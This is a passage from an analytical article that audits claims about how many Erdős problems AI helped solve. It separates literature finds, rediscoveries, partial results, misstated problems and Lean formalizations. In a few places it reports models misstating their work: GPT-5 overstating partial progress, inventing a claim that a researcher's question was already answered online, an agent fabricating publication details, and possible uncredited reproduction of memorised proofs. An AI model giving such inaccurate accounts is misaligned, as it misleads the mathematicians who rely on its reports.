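The 80 to 88 changes include any made without AI's help, so the number that AI helped with is at most 88 and probably a good deal lower.

### AI's share of those changes

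Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a mid-January 2026 story from the technology news site TechCrunch, which reported that 15 Erdős problems had moved from "open" to "solved" since Christmas and that 11 of the solutions explicitly credited AI. This small count gives some idea of AI's share.

Four of the 15 solutions did not credit AI. Unless the people who found them used AI without mentioning it, the most AI could have helped with by 12 February falls from 88 to 84. If 11 in 15 was the usual share from October onwards, AI helped with between 59 and 65 of the changes.

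That share may be too high for the whole period because it comes from about three weeks when hobbyists such as Barreto and Price were trying the new GPT-5.2 on batches of problems. It also weights every kind of credit equally, so a model that found an old paper counts as much as one that wrote a proof.

The pace before October 2025 gives another rough estimate. Quanta Magazine's count for 2024 and most of 2025 works out to about 5.6 problems a month. At that rate, about 22 problems would have changed status between October and January. The actual number was 80, which is 58 more.

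AI is the obvious explanation for much of this increase, but other things had changed too. Bloom's comment section was still new, and Feng and colleagues describe a sharp rise in attention to the database after OpenAI announced in October that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten "open" problems. Some of the people drawn by that news will have solved problems or found references without AI. On the other hand, AI may have helped with some of the 22 changes expected at the old pace.

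Both estimates are about 60, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both start from Willems's count of status changes.

The increase was also uneven. The ten solutions that GPT-5 found could account for more than a third of October's 28 changes, if the database recorded them all that month. November had three changes, fewer than the average month before anyone seriously used AI on the list. The number rose again in December and January, around when people began using GPT-5.2. This timing is consistent with AI having had an effect, but doesn't prove that it did.

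### The growth of the solved total

The net changes in Willems's table come much closer to Howlett's number. From October to January they add up to 32 + 3 + 27 + 35 = 97, and adding all of February brings the sum to 105. If February's eight changes were spread evenly over the month, three or four came by the 12th, the day the article appeared, and the total had by then grown by 100 or 101.

The 97 is the 80 problems that moved to a resolved label plus the 24 that Bloom added with a resolved label, minus six reversals and one resolved problem that he removed from the list. So about a quarter of the growth came from newly added problems rather than from problems that moved from "open" to "solved". The 97 also includes solutions that people found without AI.

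Other counts of the database support the size of this increase. On 31 October 2025, 685 of its 1,105 problems were open, leaving 420 that were not. In late January, Feng and colleagues reported 483 solved problems out of 1,179. The difference is 63, while Willems's net changes for November, December and January add up to 65. *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026), a news item from Hungary's Rényi Institute of mathematics, gives 488 solved problems on 26 February. That is 68 more than on 31 October, and adding Willems's 32 for October makes 100.

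These totals are 8 to 13 higher than Willems's, probably because Bloom's site counts problems with set-theory labels as solved, which Huschenbeth worked out from the site's colours. The gap stays roughly the same from October to February, so it has little effect on the increase.

The result depends much more on the starting date. Willems's record begins in September 2025 with 352 resolved problems, and that number had risen by 120 by the end of January. Counting from the end of October gives an increase of only 65. The increase is close to 100 only if the count starts around the beginning of October, which is a natural reading of Howlett's "since October".

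The solved total would also have been easy for a journalist to use. Feng and colleagues and the Rényi Institute both quote it with the same rounded percentage, 41%, so they may have copied it from the website. Howlett would have needed only to subtract an earlier total to get the increase.

### Green marks on the AI wiki

Howlett attributes the figure to the AI wiki, so the most direct test is to count the problems there. In the copy from early January, about 25 different problems had a green mark because AI had settled them, had helped people settle them, or had found a published solution. Adding the problems for which AI had only helped write a known proof in Lean brings the count to about 50. Both figures are approximate, partly because some entries concern only one version of a problem.

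According to TechCrunch's mid-January article, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, Tao's page listed eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself, and six more on which it had found earlier research and extended it. Those 14 and the ten published solutions from the GPT-5 search make 24. This matches the lower figure only roughly, since "progress" can include partial results.

TechCrunch's two counts are easy to confuse. The 11 solutions that credited AI were only for problems marked "solved" since Christmas. Tao's count of 14 problems is higher because his lists also covered earlier work and could include problems that were still open.

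Contributors had five more weeks to expand the page before Howlett's article. The tables that Feng and colleagues drew up at the end of January show which results could have been added. They list eight problems as solved by AI alone (#205, #281, #401, #543, #652, #728, #729 and #1051). For another eight (#333, #397, #591, #659, #705, #992, #1089 and #1105), Google DeepMind's agent had found a published solution or produced one that turned out to exist already. The tables also list three partial solutions, which would have been marked yellow on the wiki.

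If all 16 full solutions were new to the page, the count of about 25 would have risen to about 41, and the count of about 50 to about 66. Some may already have been on it, since #333 and #728 both had solutions by 4 January. But the tables leave out collaborations between people and AI, as well as published solutions that other groups had found, so the increase could have been larger.

According to Willems's figures, 36 problems moved to a resolved label for any reason in January and February. Even if AI had helped with every one of them and none was already on the wiki in early January, the count would have risen from about 25 to only about 61, far below 100.

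This limit is approximate, because contributors could have added older results they had missed, and the wiki could have listed some solutions before anyone updated the data file. Even so, a complete list of the open problems that AI had helped resolve since October should not have been much longer than the 80 to 88 problems that changed status.

Formalizations could have taken the wiki's count to 100. The page already had about 50 problems in early January with formalizations included, and AI was making it much easier to write known proofs in Lean. *From Solvers to Research* reports 184 problems in that category by the end of June. A writer who counted every green mark in February, or who included partial results and counted some problems twice, might well have reached about 100.

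Howlett's description of the number does not fit that method, because writing a known proof in Lean doesn't move a problem out of the "open" column. Formalizations of known proofs also made up about half of the early January count. If they had made up half of Howlett's 100 problems, he would probably have said so, but he never mentions Lean or formalization in the Scientific American article.

The most likely explanation is that Howlett, or someone he spoke to, mixed two sources, though nothing in the article confirms this. They may have seen that the solved total had risen by about 100 since October and used the AI wiki to describe how AI had helped. The word "column" fits a list that marks each problem as solved or open better than it fits the wiki, which sorted its entries by the kind of work AI had done. If this is what happened, the figure is roughly right for the rise in solved problems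 but too high for the number that AI helped move into the solved column.

### Changes between saved versions

Willems could find only the changes that appear between consecutive saved versions of the file, and he doesn't estimate how many he missed. This could affect the count of status changes in particular. Suppose Bloom added an open problem on Monday, someone solved it on Wednesday, and the next saved version dated from Friday. Willems's table would list the problem as already resolved when Bloom added it, although it had moved from "open" to "solved".

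If this had happened with all 24 problems in that column from October to January, there would have been 104 status changes by the end of January instead of 80. That would fit "about 100" even if no one had confused moves with additions.

It probably explains no more than a few of the 24, because Bloom has always listed solved problems as well as open ones. When Willems's record began, 352 problems were already resolved, but Quanta Magazine found only 111 status changes between January 2024 and August 2025. Most of the other 241 must have been solved before Bloom added them, or have changed status in the site's first year. Even if there had been 104 status changes, some would have reflected solutions that people found without AI.

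If someone marked a problem "solved" and then changed it back between two saved versions, neither version would show this. That could hide a mistaken claim, but it wouldn't affect the number of problems that stayed solved.

The gaps also make the dates uncertain. For example, #547 became resolved between the versions of 9 and 18 September 2026, and Willems records the change under the later date. Some of the changes he lists under October 2025 may likewise have happened in the last days of September. That could change both the October figures and the growth since the beginning of the month by a few problems.

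### The database since February

In the latest count, on 17 October 2026, Willems found 576 resolved problems out of 1,221, or 47.2%. In September 2025 the total was 352 out of 992, or 35.5%. Between those dates, 177 problems changed from another label to resolved, and 54 were already resolved when Bloom added them. After subtracting seven reversals and removals, the net increase is 224. Over this longer period, too, the problems added as resolved make up about a quarter of the growth.

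Quanta Magazine gave slightly different totals in August 2026, with 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Willems's figures are 556 for the end of July and 561 for the end of August. The gap is again about the size that the set-theory labels would produce.

Problems have changed status more slowly since Howlett's article. There were 20 changes a month on average from October to January, then 91 from February to September, or about 11 a month. That is still twice the pace before August 2025. People may have already solved many of the easy problems and found many of the forgotten references in the first few months. The slowdown doesn't mean that AI was getting worse at mathematics, since the unit distance result came in May.

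The total for October 2026 is probably too low, because it doesn't yet reflect OpenAI's large release of proofs that month.

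## How many of the solutions were already in the literature?

In early January 2026, about half of the 25 or so problems that the AI wiki listed as settled with AI's help already had a published solution. By the end of June, the share was probably nearer a third. Some of these cases were literature finds, in which someone asked a model to find an existing solution and it did. Others were rediscoveries, in which a model wrote out a solution and people later learned of an older one. Both can move a problem from "open" to "solved", but the model writes a proof only in a rediscovery, and it may have learned that proof in training.

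### The October 2025 searches

Problem #339, which started Sawhney's searches, comes from a 1980 paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham. It concerns sets for which every large enough whole number is a sum of at most r members. The question is whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members must make up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers. People on the website's forum had already discussed it. The 1980 paper is 100 pages long, contains many other problems and has about 700 citations, so checking everything that cites it would take a person a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page and got the reference for the published solution on the first try.

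Sawhney and Sellke then had GPT-5 look for a solution to every problem marked "open" or, failing that, for partial progress worth mentioning on the website. As they explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, each prompt contained a link or a screenshot and an instruction to search the internet despite the "open" label. They sent many of the queries automatically and used GPT-5 again to filter the answers. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

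The ten problems with published solutions were #223, #339, #494, #515, #621, #822, #883, #903, #1043 and #1079. For #883, the solution found was to the second of two parts. The ten with partial progress were #32, #167, #188, #750, #788, #811, #827, #829, #1011 and #1017. The searches also turned up a misprint in the statement of #1041.

Some of these references would have been hard to find with an ordinary search engine. Problem #515 is about how fast certain functions grow along a path to infinity. A 1984 paper had proved a more general result, but it was about "subharmonic" functions and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. To make the connection, a reader has to know that the logarithm of the size of Erdős's functions is subharmonic, and then check that the paper's definition covers points where the original function is zero. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that settled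 this. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

For #750, GPT-5 added a short argument. The problem asks for a certain infinite graph in which any m points include a set of nearly m/2 with no lines between them. A 1982 paper had built graphs in which nearly all of any m points split into two groups, with no lines inside either group. The larger group must contain nearly half the points, which solves the problem. GPT-5 made this easy deduction unprompted during its search. Few mathematicians would call it a discovery, and Sawhney and Sellke counted the result as partial progress from the literature.

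### "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems"

The searches became controversial because of how OpenAI staff described them, though Sellke's own post in October was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. The chapter he and Sawhney published in November lists only ten problems with partial progress, so one had presumably been dropped, but Howlett still gave the number as 11 in February.

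Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, reworded the news in a post he later deleted, writing that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers echoed him. "Found solutions" was true if it meant that GPT-5 had located them, but "previously unsolved" was false because the solutions had been in print for years.

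Bloom replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). By this account, GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that Bloom had missed in a very large literature.

GPT-5 supplied references to other people's papers, and Sawhney and Sellke checked them. OpenAI's November paper lists the ten solutions under literature search, separately from its new results. The claim of originality came from Weil. Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

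### Solutions that turned out to be old

Barreto's mistake over #333 on Christmas Day was harder to avoid, because GPT-5.2 really had written a proof. The problem is about sets of whole numbers, such as the squares, whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether every such set A has a companion set B such that each member of A is a sum of two members of B, and B has far fewer than √N members up to N when N is large.

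The answer is no, and the main part of the proof is a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977, three years before the question appeared. They showed that for most sets of n numbers up to N, the companion must have at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is about N^0.6, the smaller of the two is √N/2 once N is large, which is too many. Joining such sets for larger and larger N gives a thin set with no small companion.

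KoishiChan, the forum user who corrected Barreto, relied on an AI search. Feng and colleagues describe KoishiChan's reply as their team's response, based on the 1977 reference that their agent had found earlier in December. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches. According to Quanta Magazine, he added that he had now "fallen for this twice".

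Problem #397 concerns the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m, which is 6 for m = 2, 20 for m = 3 and 70 for m = 4. The question is whether there are only finitely many cases in which the product of some of these numbers equals the product of others. In January 2026 Neel Somani, using ChatGPT, posted a formula that gives infinitely many cases, so the answer is no. In one of them, the numbers for m = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for m = 2, 6 and 49.

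People found the older sources for #397 in stages. ChatGPT found a 2013 post by the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, while working on the problem. *Problem #397*, a copy of Bloom's page dated 14 January, credits Somani with the answer and mentions Elkies's alternative construction, which Bloom believed could also give infinitely many examples, though he had not confirmed it. The copy doesn't mention the 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, which contained essentially the same problem. Someone had noticed the match by the time Feng and colleagues published their paper a few weeks later. Feng and colleagues also report that a commenter on an olympiad forum had called the problem "too easy".

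Google DeepMind's agent found the same formula in December, before Somani did. Its version uses a different letter and starts one step later but gives identical numbers. The team gave up any claim to priority.

Somani also used GPT-5.2 Pro on #281, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980. The problem starts with an infinite list of divisors. You choose a remainder for each divisor and cross out every whole number that leaves that remainder. If almost no numbers survive, whichever remainders you choose, the problem asks whether some finite part of the list is enough to cross out nearly all numbers for every choice. GPT-5.2 Pro proved that it is, using methods from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods.

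The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao as calling the solution to #281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, and he added it to the wiki's list of new results. KoishiChan then pointed out a theorem by C. A. Rogers, which shows that the hardest case is the one where every chosen remainder is zero. Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved the result needed for that case in 1936. Together, the two results solve the problem, so #281 moved to the list of solutions later found in the literature.

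Rogers's theorem was obscure even to specialists. It appeared in a book whose authors had learned of it from Rogers, and Tao could find only three papers that cited it. He couldn't find the theorem online, which may be why AI tools didn't know of it. Feng and colleagues mention in their text that #281 turned out to be redundant, but one of their tables still includes it among eight problems that AI solved alone. They also describe #1026 as redundant, although its solution had also seemed new at first.

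The solution to #1089 was not a literature find, though it is easy to mistake for one. The problem asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. On a flat plane, for example, it takes four points to guarantee two distances, because three can form an equilateral triangle. Erdős asked how this number behaves as d grows. The agent's solution shows that, for n of at least 2, the number divided by dⁿ⁻¹ approaches 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1.

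Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Howlett writes that Gemini found this remark, but according to Feng and colleagues, the agent wrote its own solution and the team's human experts later found the remark.

### Why people had missed the old solutions

Searching online for "#339" can't lead to an older paper, because the numbering comes from Bloom's website. Mathematicians usually follow references or guess which words an author would have used. Both methods fail when the solver worked in another field or had never heard of the question, as happened with #515 and #1089. #707 is an extreme case because Marshall Hall published a counterexample in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

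Sometimes a published solution is hard to find because the paper's title doesn't identify the problem. Sawhney spent some time on #490 as a graduate student and eventually found a solution in a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

#1043 was harder still to trace. It comes from a 1958 paper that contains 15 other problems, and asks whether a certain shape, drawn from a polynomial, must cast a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Pommerenke solved it in 1961 by describing a shape whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction, but he did so in a short comment between two theorems. Even the review of his paper in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical publications, overlooked it. Most of the work was in an earlier paper of his in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

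Other solutions were unpublished or first appeared outside journals. Carl Darby solved #591, on colourings of infinite graphs, but his result remained unpublished, and a stronger theorem by Rene Schipperus came out only in 2010. Paul O'Donnell answered #705 in a 1999 doctoral thesis, followed by two articles in the journal Geombinatorics in 2000. Feng and colleagues found most of the argument for #659 in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which was missing one case.

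Feng and colleagues write that mathematicians very rarely publish a result that later turns out to be redundant. They think this happens so often with AI and Erdős problems because many of the solutions are so easy that nobody would have paid attention to them if they had come from people.

### Proofs that a model may have remembered

A language model could reproduce a published proof from its training text without naming the author, and a user might think the proof is new. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". Turning off the model's internet access wouldn't prevent it, because the model doesn't need to look the proof up.

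The team checked the agent's logs, which record the intermediate steps it wrote and the sources it opened before answering. For #397, #659 and #1089, they found no sign that it had taken its solution directly from the older one. For #659, for instance, it had not opened Sheffer's blog post. This is evidence against simple copying, but the logs can't show what the model learned in training. The agent might also have got the idea from a second-hand source that didn't cite the original.

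The log for #1089 shows that the agent never opened the 1981 paper, but it referred many times to the paper's 1983 sequel, which has almost the same authors and title, and took half of its proof from the sequel. Feng and colleagues classify the solution as a rediscovery but consider it very likely a case of subconscious plagiarism. For #75, a different Google DeepMind model produced essentially the same proof as a 1982 paper, and they found it difficult to tell from the logs whether this was rediscovery or subconscious plagiarism.

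The clearest account of the problem concerns a question that isn't on Bloom's list. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many constraints a certain kind of error-correcting code needs on a network of n points. GPT-5 first gave several wrong arguments and claimed that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a website and received an answer. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that the number is at least n/2, rounded down. The researchers then showed that this bound is exact.

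They were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was exactly the same as Alon's. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro what was already known about the question, it named Alon's paper and the right theorem. The wording may have made the difference, since the first request had been for an answer.

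A model's proof can be identical to an earlier one without being derived from it, because a problem may have one natural solution that different people would all reach. That could explain why two companies' models gave the same formula for #397, though both could also have learned it from discussions of the 2012 test. The evidence of independence is better for #281, since Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different" from the older one, and Rogers's theorem was hard to find anywhere. Earlier proofs may still have influenced the model's proof in less obvious ways.

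### What a literature find is worth

Finding an existing solution in the literature can keep mathematicians from spending time on a problem that looks open but isn't. Sawhney, for example, could have worked on something else if someone had found the 1976 paper on #490 sooner. A find can also bring a forgotten method back into use. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that it was a mistake to call the models "just a search engine", because one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

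Bloom, Tao and others began posting notes on the website when literature searches with GPT-5 and similar models found no solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the answer is probably not in print. This evidence is limited, as Rogers's theorem shows, but it is stronger than one person's failure to find a paper on Google.

A literature find is still not a solution by AI, because the proof already existed and the credit belongs to its author. A total of AI-solved problems that includes such finds partly measures how incomplete Bloom's list was. Problem #1105, for example, has two parts, and Bloom's page already mentioned the unpublished work that settles one of them. Google DeepMind's agent cited that work and a published paper on the other part, so the team counted #1105 among its eight problems with existing solutions. The agent also invented publication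 details for the unpublished work, so people still have to check the references.

Rediscoveries are harder to judge. They add nothing to what mathematicians know, except perhaps a different proof. But if the model didn't reproduce a memorized answer, a rediscovery is as good a sign of its ability as a new solution of the same difficulty. For this reason, Feng and colleagues keep rediscoveries separate from literature finds, while giving all the credit for the mathematics to the earlier authors. They also point out that experts spend time searching for an earlier source, which success stories tend to leave out.

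### The share of old solutions

Of the about 25 problems settled with AI's help on the wiki's early January lists, ten came from Sawhney and Sellke's searches. Adding #333 and #1026 makes 12, or about half. Rediscoveries were also common among the solutions that models wrote themselves. After the success with #728 that month, Tao wrote that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature.

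By the end of January, published accounts had named at least 20 problems whose solutions turned out to be in the literature already. Fifteen were literature finds, ten by Sawhney and Sellke and five by Google DeepMind's agent. The other five were the rediscoveries #281, #397, #659, #1026 and #1089. Feng and colleagues count #333 as a find because their agent gave the 1977 reference, although Barreto's solution was a rediscovery. By comparison, only seven full solutions by AI alone had no known predecessor after #281 was reclassified.

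If all 20 changed status between October and January, they made up a quarter of the 80 problems that did. The share already in the literature was probably higher, because other people were running similar searches. Sawhney and Sellke mention examples on the pages for #737 and #1008.

Howlett wrote that literature search made up "the bulk" of AI's help with about 100 problems. That would require more than 50 literature finds, but only 15 are named here. The wiki's final data, from 30 June, list 77 different problems under literature search, but these include partial results, which made up half of Sawhney and Sellke's finds. Howlett's description fits the short list of early January better than a total of 100.

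The June data also give a rough idea of how the share changed. Literature searches and the four categories for AI's own mathematical work add up to 311 problems, with some counted more than once. The 77 literature searches make up about a quarter of that total. Adding the 24 problems where someone found comparable literature after an AI had written its argument brings the share to about a third. Another 37 entries built on known literature, and these are harder to classify because an AI may have added a little or a lot to the earlier work.

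The share can rise as people find more old papers. Google DeepMind's team once thought nine of its agent's results were new, but had cut this to five by the time it published. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine put the number at four and listed nine old solutions instead of eight. Feng and colleagues think it "highly plausible" that people had already discovered even the AI solutions with no known source, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, and had never thought them worth publishing.

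## Which entries were partial results, misstated problems or checks of known proofs?

Many of the AI wiki's entries record correct work that could not change a problem's status from "open" to "solved". An AI might have improved an estimate, answered one of a problem's three questions, disproved a misstated version of a problem, or translated a known proof into Lean. Published totals can include such results too. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that an AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but the nine results came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those unambiguously resolved.

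### Partial results

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes programs that construct mathematical examples, gives each result a numerical score, and keeps working on the best ones. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a search for proofs, where an attempt either passes or fails. Scoring suits problems about how large or small something can be. But a better example usually just narrows the range of possible answers, and it settles the question only if someone has also proved that no example can do better.

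The minimum overlap problem (#36) shows how small the gains can be. Erdős considered splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups and counting, for each possible difference, the pairs with one number from each group that differ by that amount. He asked how low the largest of these counts can be. For large n it is roughly a fixed multiple of n, and the multiplier lies between 0.379 and 0.381. In 2025 AlphaEvolve lowered the upper limit on the multiplier from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

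AlphaEvolve's November 2025 entries on the wiki were small improvements, results that matched the best known one, or failures. None was a full solution. In January, TechCrunch nevertheless described them as the first batch of autonomous solutions.

A joint effort on #367 that same month answered one of the problem's two questions. Both questions are about several consecutive numbers starting at n. Each number is reduced to the prime factors that appear more than once in it, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 becomes 4, and the results are multiplied together. For 8, 9 and 10, the product is 8 × 9 × 1 = 72, which is close to 8². Erdős asked whether the product always stays below n² apart from a factor that grows very slowly, and whether it even stays below a fixed multiple of n².

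Wouter van Doorn showed that the stricter limit fails for three or more consecutive numbers if a certain identity holds, but he had not proved the identity. Tao gave it to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in about ten minutes. Tao then rewrote the proof by hand in simpler terms, and two days later Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize the argument in Lean. The main idea was van Doorn's, and the looser limit remained unsettled.

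For #871, an AI-assisted argument completed an older partial result. The problem concerns sets in which every large whole number is a sum of two members, and the number of ways to write it as such a sum grows without limit as the numbers get larger. The question is whether every such set can be split into two sets that each still produce every large number as a sum of two members. In 1989 Erdős and Melvyn Nathanson built sets that cannot be split this way, with any fixed minimum number of ways to make each large number. Those sets did not settle the problem because a fixed minimum is weaker than growth without limit. A modification of their construction met the stronger condition and showed that the answer is no. #871 is therefore a full solution, though much of the mathematics was more than 30 years old.

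Counting partly answered problems as solved can also inflate a total. Feng and colleagues report five "seemingly novel" solutions in their abstract, but in the paper they classify three of these (#654, #935 and #1040) as partial because the agent answered only one of the questions in each.

### Wordings with an easy answer

Problem #124 is about whether you can make every large enough whole number by adding powers of given starting numbers, using each power at most once. The starting numbers d can be any numbers from 3 up for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1. The powers available are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and 1, 7, 49 and so on.

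The version that Aristotle solved in November 2025 allowed the power 1, which makes the problem easy. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, and each is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it. If x is the next power on the list, then for each starting number d, the powers of d already used add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the next power of d. Since D is at least x, the earlier powers together add up to at least x − 1.

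The sums from a list with this property have no gaps. If sums of the earlier powers give every whole number up to S, and the next power x is at most S + 1, then including x gives every whole number up to S + x. So every whole number is a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7.

The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, excludes the power 1. Powers of 3, 4 and 7 then can't add up to 1 or 2, and the earlier powers can fall short of x − 1 by a fixed amount, so the simple argument no longer works. Aristotle's proof was correct but did not cover this version. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public library of problems written in Lean, the Lean statement also contained an unintended extra condition. Aristotle's proof did not use it.

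The listed wording of #1077 had a trivial counterexample. The problem asks whether a graph with enough lines must contain a large piece in which all the points have roughly the same number of neighbours. A graph can have all the required lines in a small cluster, with every other point isolated. Any such piece that contains lines must then lie inside the cluster, which can be too small. This counterexample refutes the listed wording but does little to answer the question Erdős intended.

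Some problems are misstated because they include a special case that the author would have thought too obvious to exclude. Problem #978 originally asked whether infinitely many values of a polynomial of degree k are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. For k = 3, this means that no prime divides the value, so the value must be 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values only a few times, so the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, the wording changed to require k > 3, along with other conditions.

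### A mistake by Erdős himself

The flaw in #75 was much harder to spot. The problem is to find an infinite graph whose points need ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, if no line is to join two points of the same colour. For any positive ε, once n is large enough, every finite piece of the graph with n points must also contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

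Google DeepMind's agent used a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson, which gives graphs that need ℵ₁ colours even though their finite pieces need very few. In the graph it chose, a piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours, or seven for a million points. Lines never join points of the same colour, so the most common colour gives a set of at least a seventh of the million points with no lines between them. As n grows, this share shrinks so slowly that the condition holds for every ε.

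The proof was correct, and Bloom's site had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But after consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues learned that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in a different 1995 paper. The team printed a corrected statement of a stronger version of the problem, which also limits the graph to ℵ₁ points.

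Size matters in the stronger version, which asks for a set of unconnected points that makes up at least a fixed share of every finite piece. A Google DeepMind model used a graph whose points are pairs (x, y), with x before y in some infinite ordering, and whose lines join each (x, y) to each (y, z). If you choose about half of the elements at random and keep every pair whose first element is chosen and whose second is not, no line can join two kept pairs, because their shared element would have to be both chosen and not chosen. On average you keep a quarter of the pairs, so some choice keeps at least a quarter.

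To make sure that this graph needs ℵ₁ colours, however, the proof uses more than ℵ₁ points, which the corrected question forbids. (The team also had to repair a step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about the sizes of infinite sets.)

The same study produced 50 technically correct answers that missed the intended question. Most did so because a term had several valid meanings and the team had not given the agent the definitions on Bloom's site. For example, the agent confused "strong" with "weak" completeness. A count based only on whether the proofs were correct would have included all 50 as solutions.

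### Known proofs in Lean

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the proofs in two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean. The system proved seven theorems in Lean, covering #164, #1051, #1196 and #1217. The code for #1051 is 8,513 lines long, and the code for #164 and #1217 together is 14,592. Aristotle had failed on both papers after tens of hours.

None of this work settled an open problem. Lichtman had answered #164 in 2023, and Alexeev had used OpenAI's Codex to write a Lean proof of it before *LeanMarathon* added another. Math Inc. had already formalized #1196.

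A Lean check of a new solution can help persuade people to change the problem's status, as it probably did for #728, but the status changes because the problem now has a solution. A Lean version of an old solution comes too late to affect the status.

The library behind *Formal Conjectures* marks each research statement as open or solved and uses a separate tag to link to a Lean proof. The software gives a warning if someone adds the tag to a statement still marked "open". Of the 2,923 research statements marked "solved", only 1,234 (42%) had a Lean proof.

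### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Feng and colleagues write that formal verification can't help with misread problems or missed literature. Writing a statement in code can also introduce errors. Contributors to the *Formal Conjectures* library have fixed 291 faulty statements. At least 83% of the faults came from mistranslating a clear question into Lean, and the rest came from unwritten conventions or mistakes in the source.

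A later check of 100 statements in one of the library's test sets found at least 14 that did not match the original problem. Seven had small changes of meaning that left the problem at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three weakened the claim, which could let an AI prove the statement without solving the original problem. So most faulty statements won't produce a false success, but a person still has to check what any proof of an open statement actually proves.

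Feng and colleagues' conclusion is a little too strong, because an unexpected proof can reveal that a problem was misstated. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the library, and most of the successes turn out to involve an error in the wording.

This happened with #125, the question of whether a positive share of all whole numbers are sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The first Lean version used "natural density", which exists only if the share of such sums among the numbers up to N settles on one value as N grows. After an AI agent found a proof for that version, people changed the statement to use "lower density", the lowest value that the share keeps coming close to as N grows.

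The agent then proved that the lower density is zero. Its argument uses places where a power of 3 is very close to a power of 4, roughly as 243 is to 256. Near a close enough match, many different pairs give the same sums, which cuts the share to at most 99% of its earlier value. There are infinitely many such places, so repeating the step pushes the share as low as you like. The proof doesn't settle whether the share rises again in between.

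### The recount of 9 out of 353

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus, the agent that settled #125, on all 353 Erdős statements marked "open" in the *Formal Conjectures* library in early February 2026. They wrote in their abstract that the agent resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems", and The Decoder repeated this wording in *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Aarhus University, where one of the co-authors works, called them "formalized open problems", which is closer to what the team counted, because the library often has separate statements for the parts of a problem and for variants mentioned in Bloom's commentary.

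Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine successes back to the numbered problems in the database. The table gives the position in August 2026.

| Problem | Statements counted | What the agent settled | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| #152 | 1 | The main question | Resolved |
| #846 | 1 | The main question | Resolved |
| #125 | 1 | The lower-density question | Resolved |
| #26 | 1 | A variant by Gérald Tenenbaum | Resolved |
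| #741 | 2 | Both parts, one of them depending on the meaning of "density" | Marked solved |
| #12 | 2 | Two of three parts | Open |
| #138 | 1 | A variant posed by Erdős | Open |

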